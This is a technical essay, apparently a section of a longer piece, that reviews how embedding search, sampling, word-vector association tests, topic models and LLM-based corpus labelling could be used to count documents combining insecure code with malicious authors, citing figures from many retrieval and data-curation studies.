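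The tests also included irrelevant sentences that copied the form of the question. Three of the four models gave these a higher average score than the useful clues for every type of question. The fourth, Jina-v3-retrieval, which embeds questions and passages differently, did so for only one of the three types. When an irrelevant sentence scores higher than a useful clue, no cut-off can keep the clue and exclude the sentence.

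### Reading a sample from each score band

A standard fix is to divide the ranking into bands, read a random sample from each, and multiply the share of positives in the sample by the number of documents in the band. The sum across bands is an estimate of the total. If the readers judge correctly, this estimate is right on average even when the embedding is poor, because the scores are used only to group documents for sampling and the readers decide which ones count.

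The difficulty is at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose a team ranks the invented corpus by similarity to a query for insecure code and reads 1,000 documents from each of four bands of the ranking. The last column shows the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance.

| Invented corpus: band | Documents with insecure code | Expected in the sample | Standard error of the estimate |
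|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 million | 400,000 | 400 | 15,000 |
| Next 9 million | 270,000 | 30 | 49,000 |
| Next 90 million | 180,000 | 2 | 130,000 |
| Last 900 million | 150,000 | 0.17 | 370,000 |

The embedding works well here, since the top band has 400 times the base rate. But the sample from the last band will most likely contain no insecure code, and the estimate will then leave out 150,000 documents. If the sample does contain one insecure document, it adds 900,000 to the estimated total. Finding none in 1,000 is also weak evidence that none exist, because by the usual 95% standard it is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 2.7 million documents in that band.

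The overall standard error is about 390,000 on a true total of 1,000,000. Reading 4,000 documents at random, without any embedding, would give an error of 500,000. The team could reduce the error to about 280,000 by taking two thirds of its documents from the last band, but most of what it read would then be recipes and football reports.

Documents with both insecure code and a malicious author are even harder to find. An author who hides a motive writes code that looks ordinary, so these documents may well be over-represented in the last band. If half of the 20,000 were there, only one document in 90,000 in that band would have both. A team that missed all the insecure code in that band, including these documents, would calculate a lift of 5.9 instead of 10, even if it knew the exact number of malicious authors.

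### Missed matches on simple queries

The number of positives that end up at the bottom depends on the embedding model, and some good models fail on surprisingly easy tasks. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short texts that each list things an invented person likes. The 1,000 queries all have the form "who likes X?", and exactly two texts answer each one. The researchers compared embedding models with BM25, a word search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

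| Method | Recall in the top 2 | Recall in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (a vector for every token) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever (one vector per text) | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| Gemini Embed (one vector per text) | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embed (one vector per text) | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Word search does better here because the query and the answer use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms in a smaller, 46-text version of the dataset, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3 Embed's by 38.9%. Most of the embedding models then did better than BM25.

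They designed LIMIT around a geometric argument. A query returns the k documents closest to it, and a corpus of n documents contains a huge number of possible sets of k. Suppose that for each set some query gives all its documents higher scores than the rest, with a gap of at least 2γ. Then the queries for any two different sets must themselves be at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many such points:

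number of sets of k documents ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

The number of dimensions d is how many numbers each vector has. For a billion documents and a gap of 0.2, vectors need at least 713 dimensions to make every set of 100 documents retrievable. Bangachev and colleagues later showed that the dimension needed for the largest possible gap grows roughly in proportion to the set size k but only logarithmically with the size of the corpus. Set size is therefore a bigger obstacle than corpus size, and counting a concept involves very large sets, with 20,000 documents in even the smallest cell of the invented table.

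But the bound applies to retrieving every possible set of documents, including random ones that nobody would search for. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell in advance which kinds of set a model will fail on, so the theorem doesn't show that a model would fail on insecure code by malicious authors.

A shortage of dimensions may not explain the results on LIMIT either. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k documents, which means five dimensions for LIMIT's sets of two. Weller and colleagues reply that this construction generally needs infinitely precise numbers. But they also found that 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 texts when they fitted the vectors directly to the answers, while real models with thousands of dimensions failed on the same texts.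 That suggests the main problem is what the models learn.

*Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) describes a test closer to what counting requires. Its dataset, CapRetrieval, has 3,024 captions of images from personal phones and 404 short queries. The researchers labelled every pair of query and caption, more than a million, so they knew what a search had missed. They scored the order of the top ten results on a scale where 100 is perfect. Word matching with BM25 scored 66.5 and the best embedding model scored 86.6. People scored 97.8 on a tenth of the data.

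Embeddings had the largest advantage on queries with complex conditions. A small model called BGE beat BM25 on 73% of these and did worse on 7%. On queries for a single thing, it did better on 28% and worse on 40%, sometimes missing captions that contained the exact query. Other mistakes came from matching only half of a concept. A search for "purple flower" returned purple butterflies, and handling lavender correctly in that search requires information about its colour.

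The same researchers then trained BGE on keywords and summaries that a language model had written for other captions. Its score rose from 78.9 to 91.8, but its score on a separate video search test fell from 69.9 to 65.2. For a query seeking the Chinese edition of the second season of a show called *Alone*, one of their keyword-trained models gave too much weight to the season and the language and too little to the show. Tuning an embedding to find one concept could therefore make it worse at finding the other, and the lift depends on both.

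### Documents about malice and documents that show it

People searching for a concept usually describe it in general terms and hope to find particular cases. Ravfogel and colleagues found that ordinary embedding models tend to return texts that resemble the description instead. Given the query "an architect designing a building", such a model ranks a sentence about what architects do above "Frank Lloyd Wright designed Fallingwater".

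The researchers tried to fix this by having GPT-3 write correct and misleading descriptions of about 166,000 Wikipedia sentences, then training an encoder to place each sentence near its correct descriptions. They tested it by searching 9.55 million sentences for matches to 201 descriptions and having people judge the top five results for each. People accepted an average of 3.9 of the five, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for four existing models. This is a large improvement in precision among the top results, but the test couldn't measure recall because the researchers didn't know how many matching sentences the collection contained. In a separate test with planted sentences, their model returned fewer of the wrong ones but also missed some of the right ones.

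*Plot Retrieval as an Assessment of Abstract Semantic Association* (2023) gives an example from Dickens in which both an embedding model and BM25 fail. The query describes Carton using drugs or something similar to knock a man out. In the novel, Carton's hand is "close and firm at his nostrils", the man struggles faintly, and then lies insensible on the ground. The passage never mentions a drug. The embedding model returned a different scene with Carton in it, and BM25 returned one containing the words "it is too late".

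Embeddings still do poorly on queries that require reasoning. BRIGHT is a collection of complex questions whose relevant documents often share few words with them. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3's embedding model on 70% of BRIGHT's questions. Its recall was 98% on those questions but 24.5% on the rest. For each question, they retrieved exactly as many documents as were relevant, a number that someone counting a concept doesn't have because it is what they are trying to find.

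Wikum and colleagues also used the correct answers to look for the best possible query vector for each question. Recall with these vectors was above 95% on nearly all of their datasets. They conclude that the document vectors are good enough and that the models fail at turning a question into the right vector. It is less clear that the document vectors capture the concepts, because with hundreds of dimensions and only a few relevant documents per question, a vector that separates those few from the rest may exist even if they have little in common. The main exception to the high recall was a dataset whose questions typically had more than 500 relevant documents, which fits this explanation.

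A query such as "code written by someone who means harm" has several of these problems. It would probably return malware guides, news about break-ins and advertisements for virus scanners, all of which are about malicious code. It would probably miss the macro for the old boss, which is code by a malicious person, because little in the macro resembles the query.

The difference between "malicious code" and "code by malicious people" is also in how the words are arranged, since the words are nearly the same. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, studied a similar problem in models that match images to captions. These models often can't distinguish "a red car and a blue dog" from "a blue car and a red dog". Lo proves that learning the difference barely improves their performance in training, because they are trained to distinguish the right caption from wrong ones, and a wrong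 caption almost never consists of the same words in another order. Text models trained on random mismatched pairs may have the same weakness, though Lo did not test them.

Negation is another case where a small change of wording reverses the meaning. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) tested search models on pairs of documents that differ only by a negation. Most did no better than random ranking, and models with one vector per text were among the worst. With such a model, the sentence about finding no evidence that a developer was malicious could score as highly as one accusing him, though newer models may have improved.

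Embeddings may also struggle to separate insecure code from secure code, which the comparison requires. A safe version of the database lookup in the last section passes the visitor's name separately:

`db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`

Both lines look up a user by name in the same table, so a general-purpose embedding would probably place them close together. The security hole is a small part of the text, like the colour of the flower.

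### Reading the association from the distance between concepts

Another approach is to use embeddings, which don't require a search for documents. If the vectors reflect how people use words, the distance between two concepts' vectors might measure their association.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced a test of this kind in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-Like Biases* (2017). Their Word Embedding Association Test compares two sets of words, X and Y, by their closeness to two further sets, here P for pleasant words and U for unpleasant ones. For each word w in X or Y, it computes:

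s(w) = average of cos(w, p) over P − average of cos(w, u) over U

The result of the whole test is an effect size:

effect size = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

The effect size was 1.50 with flowers as X, insects as Y, and vectors trained on a large crawl of the web. The maximum is about 2, so flower names were much closer to the pleasant words than insect names were. In a related test, the closeness of 50 occupations to female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers in each occupation who are women. Such distances can evidently carry information about frequencies.

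X could be words for insecure code, Y words for secure code, P words for malice and U words for goodwill. This is close to the comparison that the persona explanation needs. But the test uses word vectors, so like word search, it misses flaws that nobody names. The effect size is also measured in standard deviations across the chosen words, so it might hardly change if all the documents about software security became ten times rarer but kept the same wording.

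Cosine similarity also differs from co-occurrence because it reflects whether two words appear in similar surroundings. "Flaw" and "vulnerability" do, so their vectors would be similar even if no document contained both words.

For one common kind of word vector, the link to co-occurrence is exact under ideal conditions. Levy and Goldberg proved this in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) for a method called skip-gram with negative sampling. It gives every word two vectors, one (w) for the word itself and one (c) for its role as a neighbour of other words. During training, the program sees real pairs of neighbouring words, each accompanied by k random pairs, and learns to tell them apart. Real pairs of two given words turn up in proportion to P(w, c), and random ones in proportion to k × P(w) × P(c). The best guess at the odds that a pair is real is therefore the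 lift divided by k. The method represents the logarithm of those odds by w · c, so:

w · c = log(lift) − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

A table of these values, with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour, is the table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) shifted down by log k. Training factorises this table, which means splitting it into two smaller ones that hold the vectors. If two words have a lift of 10 and k is 5, w · c is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. Someone with only the vectors could reverse the calculation to recover the lift.

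The equation holds exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions, and with the usual few hundred it is approximate. It also applies only to words within a few places of each other, so it misses an association spread across a page. Caliskan and colleagues mainly used a different kind of vector, and they measured the cosine between two word vectors, not the w · c in the proof.

Even an exact lift doesn't determine how many documents contain both concepts. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 2,000,000 of them by malicious authors. A lift of 10 means 20,000 documents with both concepts if insecure code occurs in 1,000,000 documents, but only 20 if it occurs in 1,000. These base rates have to come from a count, and anyone who has the corpus can also count the words and calculate their PMI without the approximation.

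Modern embedding models can compare whole phrases, such as "insecure code" and "malicious author", but no similar proof exists for these models. They are trained to match texts that belong together. Under the Mxbai model that Wang and colleagues tested, even random sentences had a similarity of 0.37 to a question. A cosine similarity of 0.5 between the two phrases might mean that malicious authors often write insecure code, or only that both phrases are about computer security.

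## Can topic models discover the concepts on their own?

Unlike word search and embedding search, a topic model doesn't need a researcher to write a description first. It sorts the words of a corpus into recurring themes, which people then name. One of the themes could in principle be malice or carelessness, but topic models mostly find subject matter. They are a poor way to count insecure code by malicious authors, though they can help someone decide where to look for it.

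### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003. In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. In a topic about databases, for example, "query" has a high probability. Each document is a mixture of topics, with shares that add up to 100%.

The model assumes that documents come about in three steps, which Blei and Lafferty (2007), in *A correlated topic model of Science*, set out in a slightly modified form:

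1. Draw the document's topic shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to one.
2. For each word in the document, pick a topic at random according to those shares.
3. Pick the word at random according to that topic's probabilities.

Nobody writes this way, but the assumption gives every word in a document a probability:

P(word w in document d) = Σ (share of topic k in d) × P(w | topic k)

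Fitting a topic model means finding the topics, and each document's share of each topic, that would make the observed words likely. One common method, Gibbs sampling, starts by assigning every word in the corpus to a random topic. It then goes through the words repeatedly, drawing a new topic for each one. The chance of drawing a topic is roughly proportional to its current share of the document times the word's current probability in that topic. After many passes, words that often occur in the same documents end up in the same topics.

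### A forum answer with an unsafe query

Suppose somebody on a programming forum asks how to look up a customer from a web form. The reply contains the unsafe database query from earlier and a few sentences about tables and pages. Partway through fitting, the program reaches the word "table" in this reply:

| Invented example: topic | Current share of the reply | P("table") in the topic | Product | Chance of being drawn |
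|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 55% | 2% | 0.0110 | 87% |
| Web development | 35% | 0.4% | 0.0014 | 11% |
| Furniture | 1% | 3% | 0.0003 | 2% |

"Table" is most typical of the furniture topic, but the rest of the reply makes databases a far more likely topic. The program will probably estimate that the reply is a little over half databases and about a third web development.

That description is sensible, but it leaves out the security hole. LDA ignores word order, and researchers usually strip out punctuation first, including the quotation marks and plus signs that contained the flaw. The unsafe line then becomes "query select from users where name name", and the safe version from the last section becomes "db execute select from users where name name".

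The author's motive is missing too, since the same reply gets the same shares whether an attacker or a careless volunteer posts it.

### Why intent rarely becomes a topic

LDA can find only themes that have their own vocabulary. Most subjects have one, but carelessness doesn't. Irony uses the vocabulary of whatever it mocks, so documents that share a sarcastic tone are spread over many topics. A ransom note contains words typical of malice, but a malicious spreadsheet macro titled "Free invoice template" does not.

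Common words can cause a topic model to assign the wrong topic, even for plain subjects. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an encyclopedia article about a classical music festival in Chicago's Grant Park. LDA assigned it to a topic whose top words were "city", "building", "area", "new" and "park".

Rare concepts are also harder for a topic model to discover, because their topics would have to be far smaller than average. In a model with 200 topics, the average topic accounts for 0.5% of the words in the corpus. In the invented corpus, only 0.1% of documents contain insecure code, and only 0.002% both contain insecure code and have a malicious author.

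LDA's topic shares are also unsuited to representing motives, because they must add up to 100%. A reply can be entirely about databases and entirely malicious, but LDA would have to split the 100% between the two.

### Topics that appear together

Suppose that LDA did find one topic for insecure code and another for malice. The association would then be a tendency for documents with a large share of one to have a large share of the other. LDA can't represent such a tendency, because of the Dirichlet distribution in its first step. Blei and Lafferty point out that one can simulate a Dirichlet draw by drawing an independent random number for each topic and dividing by the total. The shares are therefore almost independent, with a slight negative correlation because a larger share for one topic leaves less for the others. For K equally common topics, the correlation between any two shares is:

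correlation = −1 / (K − 1)

With 100 topics, this correlation is about −0.01. The Dirichlet is only a prior, an assumption about the shares made before the program processes the words. In a long document the words can outweigh the prior, so the fitted shares may still show that two topics tend to occur together. In a short document the prior has more influence and can hide a weak association.

Blei and Lafferty built the correlated topic model to repair this. It first draws a score for each topic from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for several numbers at once. The distribution includes a covariance for every pair of topics, which sets how strongly their scores rise and fall together. The model then turns the scores η into shares:

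share of topic i = exp(η_i) / Σ exp(η_j)

If the topics are genetics, disease and X-ray astronomy, scores of 1, 1 and 0 give shares of 42%, 42% and 16%, while scores of 0, 0 and 1 give 21%, 21% and 58%. If the covariance between genetics and disease is high, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so articles with a lot about genetics tend to have a lot about disease too.

Blei and Lafferty compared the two models on 1,452 articles that the journal *Science* published in 1960. The correlated model predicted unseen articles better than LDA at every number of topics they tried. LDA did best with about 30 topics and the correlated model with about 90. The correlated model's advantage was clearest when only a few words of an article were available. Words about one topic raised the probability it gave to related topics, which reduced its uncertainty about the remaining words by roughly 10%.

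This fixes the prior but not the other problems. The topics are still lists of words, so they don't capture the flaw in the forum reply. The model also gives a covariance between scores, not a lift. To count documents, a researcher would have to decide how much of a document a topic must make up, much like choosing the similarity cut-off for embeddings. The researcher must also choose the number of topics in advance. *The Discrete Infinite Logistic Normal Distribution* (Paisley, Wang and Blei, 2011) introduced a model that removes this requirement and keeps the correlations between topics, for instance between elections and the military.

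### Do the topics make sense to people?

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests of whether topics are meaningful. In the word intrusion test, people saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with one word from another topic, and picked the word that didn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", the intruder is "apple". In the topic intrusion test, people saw the start of a document and four topics, and picked the topic to which the model had not assigned a high share of the document.

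Many topics passed. One that failed had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder. The correlated topic model usually predicted new text best but did worst with the human judges. Part of the reason may be that the intruder could come from a closely correlated topic and seem to fit. Chang and colleagues concluded that their results support using topics to explore a corpus.

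Human tests are slow, so developers turned to automatic scores of coherence. The most common is a version of the lift between a topic's top words, averaged or added up over all pairs:

NPMI = log(lift) / −log P(both words)

The division keeps the score at or below 1. If "insecure code" and "malicious author" were single words with their frequencies in the invented corpus, their score would be log(10) / log(50,000), or 0.21.

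In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) checked 40 papers that presented newer topic models based on neural networks and found that none had used human judges. They then compared LDA with two neural models, with at least 15 people judging each topic. One neural model clearly scored best on the automatic measure. People found intruders more easily in that model's topics but gave LDA's topics higher ratings. Even with the best automatic measures, about a fifth of the differences found between two sets of topics did not appear in the human judgments.

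Human judges can be wrong about a corpus too. One LDA topic from the *New York Times* included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", and only 23% of people found the intruder. But the topic was real, because the newspaper prints property listings. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025) uses a test that is closer to how researchers work. People read several documents from a topic, name the category and apply it to other documents. The best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator at this task.

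### Do the same topics come back?

A count is of little use if it changes whenever someone refits the model. In *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022) ran LDA and four neural models ten times each on 16 combinations of dataset, vocabulary and number of topics, varying the technical settings between runs. To compare two runs, they paired the most similar topics and measured how much their ranked word lists differed, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for no overlap.

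LDA's distances ranged from 0.22 to 0.41, and the neural models' from 0.38 to 0.84. In the run that differed most from the first, LDA's topic about storms still began with "tropical", "depression", "storm" and "hurricane". LDA also agreed best with human categories in most comparisons. The researchers examined 35 recent papers on neural models, and none had compared models on stability.

For counting, though, the documents matter more than the words. When the researchers ranked documents by their share of each topic, even LDA's distances were between 0.62 and 0.80. Some of that distance may come from documents with nearly equal shares swapping ranks. Still, a count of the documents "in" a topic could differ a good deal between two runs whose topics look the same.

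### Clusters of embeddings

BERTopic, a popular tool by Maarten Grootendorst, replaces word counts with embeddings. According to *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025), BERTopic computes an embedding for each document, compresses the embeddings to fewer dimensions with UMAP, and finds dense clusters with HDBSCAN. It then describes each cluster by words that are common in it and rarer elsewhere.

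Safe and unsafe database queries would probably still end up in the same cluster. Clustering also makes co-occurrence harder to measure. In the basic version, each document belongs to at most one cluster, so none can be in both an insecure-code cluster and a malice cluster, and the measured lift would be zero whatever the corpus contained.

Zheng and colleagues tried to find more abstract themes by replacing words with features from inside a language model. They extracted these features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break down a model's internal activity, and had another language model write a short description of each. They then counted how often each feature was strongly active in a document and ran LDA on those counts. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, ordinary LDA found religion and some broad poetic themes, while LDA on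 the feature counts found religion as well as topics on race and on historical and civic concepts.

Because some features represent style and tone, this approach is more likely than word lists to find sarcasm or hostility. But the LDA version keeps the Dirichlet prior, so it has the same difficulty with topics that appear together. The method is also unsettled. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that a sparse autoencoder is already a kind of topic model. Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, found that the best features for estimating a document's topics differ from the best features for describing those topics.

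### Topics written by a language model

TopicGPT uses a language model to propose the topics. GPT-4 reads a sample of about 1,000 documents, one at a time, along with the list of topics so far. It either assigns the document to a topic on the list or adds a new one with a name and a one-sentence description. The program then merges near-duplicates and drops rare topics. Finally, a cheaper model assigns topics to the other documents and quotes a passage to support each choice. A document can have several topics without being divided into shares among them, which avoids the Dirichlet problem.

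Pham and colleagues compared the output of topic models with human categories on Wikipedia articles and summaries of US Congressional bills. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, TopicGPT scored 0.74 on the articles and 0.57 on the bills, LDA scored 0.64 and 0.52, and BERTopic scored 0.58 and 0.39. Two identical runs of TopicGPT on the bills agreed at 0.95, but a run with a different sample of documents agreed with the original at only 0.67. TopicGPT cost about $100 per dataset.

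Rare concepts are again the problem. In the bills, TopicGPT lost the topic "Culture" when it dropped rare topics, because only 23 of the 32,661 documents were about it. That is 0.07%, close to the 0.1% for insecure code in the invented corpus. A sample of 1,000 documents from that corpus would contain one with insecure code on average, and none 37% of the time. For the bills, Pham and colleagues removed topics that came up fewer than ten times. A researcher could add "insecure code" to the list by hand, but the method would then apply a fixed taxonomy instead of discovering concepts.

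The topics can also be too general. Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, had 120 people answer questions about a collection of documents using different tools. Topics from language models were easier to read and generally led to better answers than LDA's, but they were often too generic on specialised text. For 2,000 invented science-fiction summaries built around 16 themes, TopicGPT produced just four topics. The researchers' own tool did better on most clustering measures by letting people accept or correct a language model's suggestions, and people had to label only about 50 documents.

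### Using topics to aim a search

A topic model is most useful here for narrowing down where to look. LDA can run on ordinary processors, and a researcher can fit it to a sample and then estimate topic shares for the remaining documents. It may also find places that nobody would have thought to search, such as the property listings in the newspaper. A topic's top words can also suggest search terms, which Blair and Maron had to find by hand.

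Suppose that 20 million documents in the invented corpus are mainly about databases or web development, and that these include 600,000 of the million documents with insecure code. Insecure code would then appear in 3% of them, which is 30 times the base rate. If they also include 60% of the documents with both concepts, a team would have to read about 33,000 documents from these topics to find 20 with both, instead of a million from the whole corpus. That is still a lot of reading. The team would also need a sample from outside these topics, because malicious authors may well write about other subjects. The macro for the old boss, for example, would probably be in a topic about invoices.

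Because LDA can't detect the flaw in insecure code, a topic about databases contains both secure and insecure code. This is useful if people or a classifier can then label the code and the motives, because they can test the persona explanation by comparing authors who write about the same subject.

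## Can a language model label the whole corpus, and at what price?

A large language model can try to label both the code and the motives, because it follows a written definition and doesn't depend on particular words. Developers of training corpora already sort billions of web pages by subject and quality, using a language model or a small model trained on its labels. Adding two labels for the insecure-code question would be affordable, and labelling a sample would cost far less than labelling the whole corpus. Checking whether the labels for motives are right would be much harder.

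### How a small model learns from a large one

A large model is too slow to read a whole web corpus cheaply, so developers use it to train a small one:

1. Write a definition of the label.
2. Have a large model apply it to a sample of documents.
3. Compare some of these labels with people's.
4. Train a small model to imitate the large model's labels, which researchers call distillation.
5. Run the small model on every document.

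The pattern spread with FineWeb-Edu, the corpus that SoftMatcha 2 searched. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) wanted to pick the educational pages out of 15 trillion tokens of web text. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B score 460,000 random pages on a scale from 0 to 5. To keep it from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts, they told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They then fitted a simple regression to predict Llama's score from a page's embedding.

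On 50,000 pages held back for testing, the regression had an F1 of 82% at finding pages that score 3 or more. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Running the regression on all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors.

The 82% measures agreement with Llama, whose labels the researchers treated as correct, so it doesn't account for Llama's own mistakes. Checks against human labels are often small. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to choose the large model and the prompt. Researchers labelled 50 Romanian web texts by hand, and the other 50 were translated texts that kept their FineWeb-Edu scores.

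A score also needs a cut-off, as embedding similarity does. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering FineWeb-Edu's cut-off from 3 to 2 roughly quadruples the text it keeps as "educational", from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion. A yes-or-no label avoids the cut-off, but borderline cases then depend on how the definition is worded.

### Essential-Web's 23.6 billion documents

Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Essential-Web v1.0* to label each of 23.6 billion documents in twelve categories. Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, labelled 104.6 million documents. The researchers then trained a version with 0.5 billion parameters on a sample of these labelled documents.

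The small model labels about 70 documents per second on one GPU, compared with 1.4 for the large one. Its smaller size accounts for only a factor of 3.6. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster. The rest of the speedup came from leaving out the 2,104 tokens of instructions, which the small model no longer needs after training.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared both models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,017 random documents. Two labellers sometimes agree by luck, so they used a version of Cohen's kappa:

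κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of documents on which the labellers agree, and P_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A labeller could give up to two labels per category, and two labellers agreed if they had at least one label in common.

| Category | κ, large model | κ, small model |
|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | 0.88 | 0.88 |
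| Very fine subject | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Debris from extracting the text | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Mean of all twelve | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Average agreement barely fell, but agreement on extraction debris fell sharply. The small model agreed with the reference models on that category 79% of the time, compared with the 71% expected by chance.

The small model's result on technical correctness is harder to interpret. On a separate set of scientific documents, its agreement was 94%, compared with 77% for its teacher, but the agreement expected by chance was also higher, at 78% compared with 55%. Hojel and colleagues suggest that both values may be high because a few labels dominate or because counting one shared label as agreement is too lenient. In either case, a good score is weak evidence of accuracy on a label that applies to one document in a thousand.

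### Do any existing labels record intent?

Essential-Web's categories cover subject at three levels of detail, two versions of document type, and the kind of knowledge and thinking a page shows. They also cover reasoning depth, educational level, technical correctness, and two kinds of damage from crawling. None covers why the author wrote the page.

The category closest to insecure code is technical correctness, but a labeller could reasonably call the unsafe database query from earlier correct, because it returns the right customer. The document type "Spam / Ads" does imply a motive, though a different one.

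One of Essential-Web's two lists of document types comes from WebOrganizer, which Wettig, Lo and colleagues built to sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats (*Organize the Web*, 2025). *Organize the Web* says that format concerns a page's "style, intent and venue", but the label captures only the intent that the kind of page implies. An attacker's answer and a careless volunteer's answer on a programming site would both be labeled "Q&A Forum".

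WebOrganizer shows that written definitions can capture what clustering misses. Wettig and colleagues sorted the documents into 24 clusters by their embeddings and measured how much the clusters overlapped with the labels, using a score that is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The overlap was 0.46 with topic but only 0.13 with format. They also used the NPMI score from the last section to measure associations between the machine labels for topic and format. Most pairs scored close to zero, with exceptions such as software development and documentation. Measuring the association between insecure code and malice would use the same method with two new labels.

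The broadest set of labels comes from *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026). Its models describe a document by 18 properties, and the largest model has labelled over three billion documents. One property is content safety, with a "harmful" level that includes hate speech and dangerous how-to guides. The instructions include the words "Intent matters", to separate teaching about a harmful topic from promoting it. But the label records only the level of safety, so it doesn't show whether a "harmful" page has anything to do with code, and it can miss a malicious page that looks safe.

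| Label set | Amount labelled | Small model | What the labels cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 15 trillion tokens | Regression on embeddings | Educational quality |
| WebOrganizer | 200 billion tokens | 140 million parameters | Topic and format |
| Essential-Web | 23.6 billion documents | 0.5 billion parameters | Twelve categories of subject, type and quality |
| propella-1 | Over 3 billion documents | 4 billion parameters | 18 properties, including safety and commercial bias |

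### Two new definitions

Someone counting insecure code and malicious authors would therefore have to define both labels carefully. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks on their definitions, testing them in pilot rounds, and ended up with a manual of about 8,000 words. Wettig and colleagues revised their categories after reviewing the model's labels, and merged comment sections with discussion forums because the labels for those pages were uncertain. Merging is sensible for organising a corpus, but if the labels for careless and malicious authors were uncertain, merging them would remove the distinction the count depends on.

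The definition of insecure code has to account for flaws that depend on something outside the page. For example, a function that opens any file by name is harmless in a private script but dangerous behind a public website. The definition of a malicious author has to separate the author from people quoted or imagined on the page, such as the blackmailer in a security company's report.

The labeller's input also has to include the code. In the German project *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), the small models read only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, although the large model had read up to 4,096. Essential-Web keeps only the beginning, a random piece from the middle, and the end of documents longer than 30,000 characters. These cuts hardly matter for labelling a page's subject, but they can remove a security hole, which may be only one line long.

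Some corpora have lost much of their code before any labelling starts. When building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues removed pages containing a curly bracket and lines mentioning JavaScript. Many programming languages use curly brackets heavily, so a count in FineWeb would cover an unusual selection of code. That selection is right for studying a model trained on FineWeb, but it represents GPT-4o's training data poorly. Essential-Web does not apply some of its filters to pages that look like code.

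The labeller for malice also needs an "intent cannot be told" option. Without it, the model has to guess, and the count won't show how often it guessed. Essential-Web has a similar label, "Indeterminate", for documents with too little context to judge their quality. Suppose that, for the million documents with insecure code in the invented corpus, the model labels 10,000 authors "malicious", 690,000 "not malicious" and 300,000 "intent cannot be told". P(malicious|insecure) could then be anything from 1% to 31%, so reporting only 1% would be misleading.

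Finally, the researcher must choose between one prompt for both labels and a separate prompt for each. One prompt is cheaper because the model reads each document only once. In *Gaperon* (2025), a single prompt returns a quality score, a short justification, a topic and a document type, but the small classifier learned only the quality score. *Repetition over Diversity* trained a separate small model for each of three scores.

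Labelling both concepts in one prompt is risky when the goal is to measure their association. A model that has just written "insecure" may be more likely to write "malicious", which would create some of the association the researcher wants to measure. Separate prompts remove this influence, but the same model may still connect the two ideas.

Essential-Web provides some evidence that the measured overlap between categories depends on which model does the labelling. On the same 2,017 documents, with the same definitions, the average overlap was 0.063 with GPT-4o's labels, 0.079 with the 32-billion-parameter model's, and 0.092 with the small model's. All three values are low, but the highest is about 46% above the lowest.

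### Agreement about topics, agreement about motives

High agreement on subject and quality doesn't show that a model can label intent. In the Essential-Web results, the large model agreed with the reference models far more on broad subject than on technical correctness, which takes more judgement. Labelling intent probably takes even more judgement, and in cases like the forum answers described earlier, intent can't be determined from the text.

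People disagree even about easier labels. Hojel and colleagues had six people label 1,150 documents by subject, document type, reasoning depth and educational level, with three people labeling each half. The average kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between two people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and one of two strong language models. The kappa between the two models was 0.81. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people.

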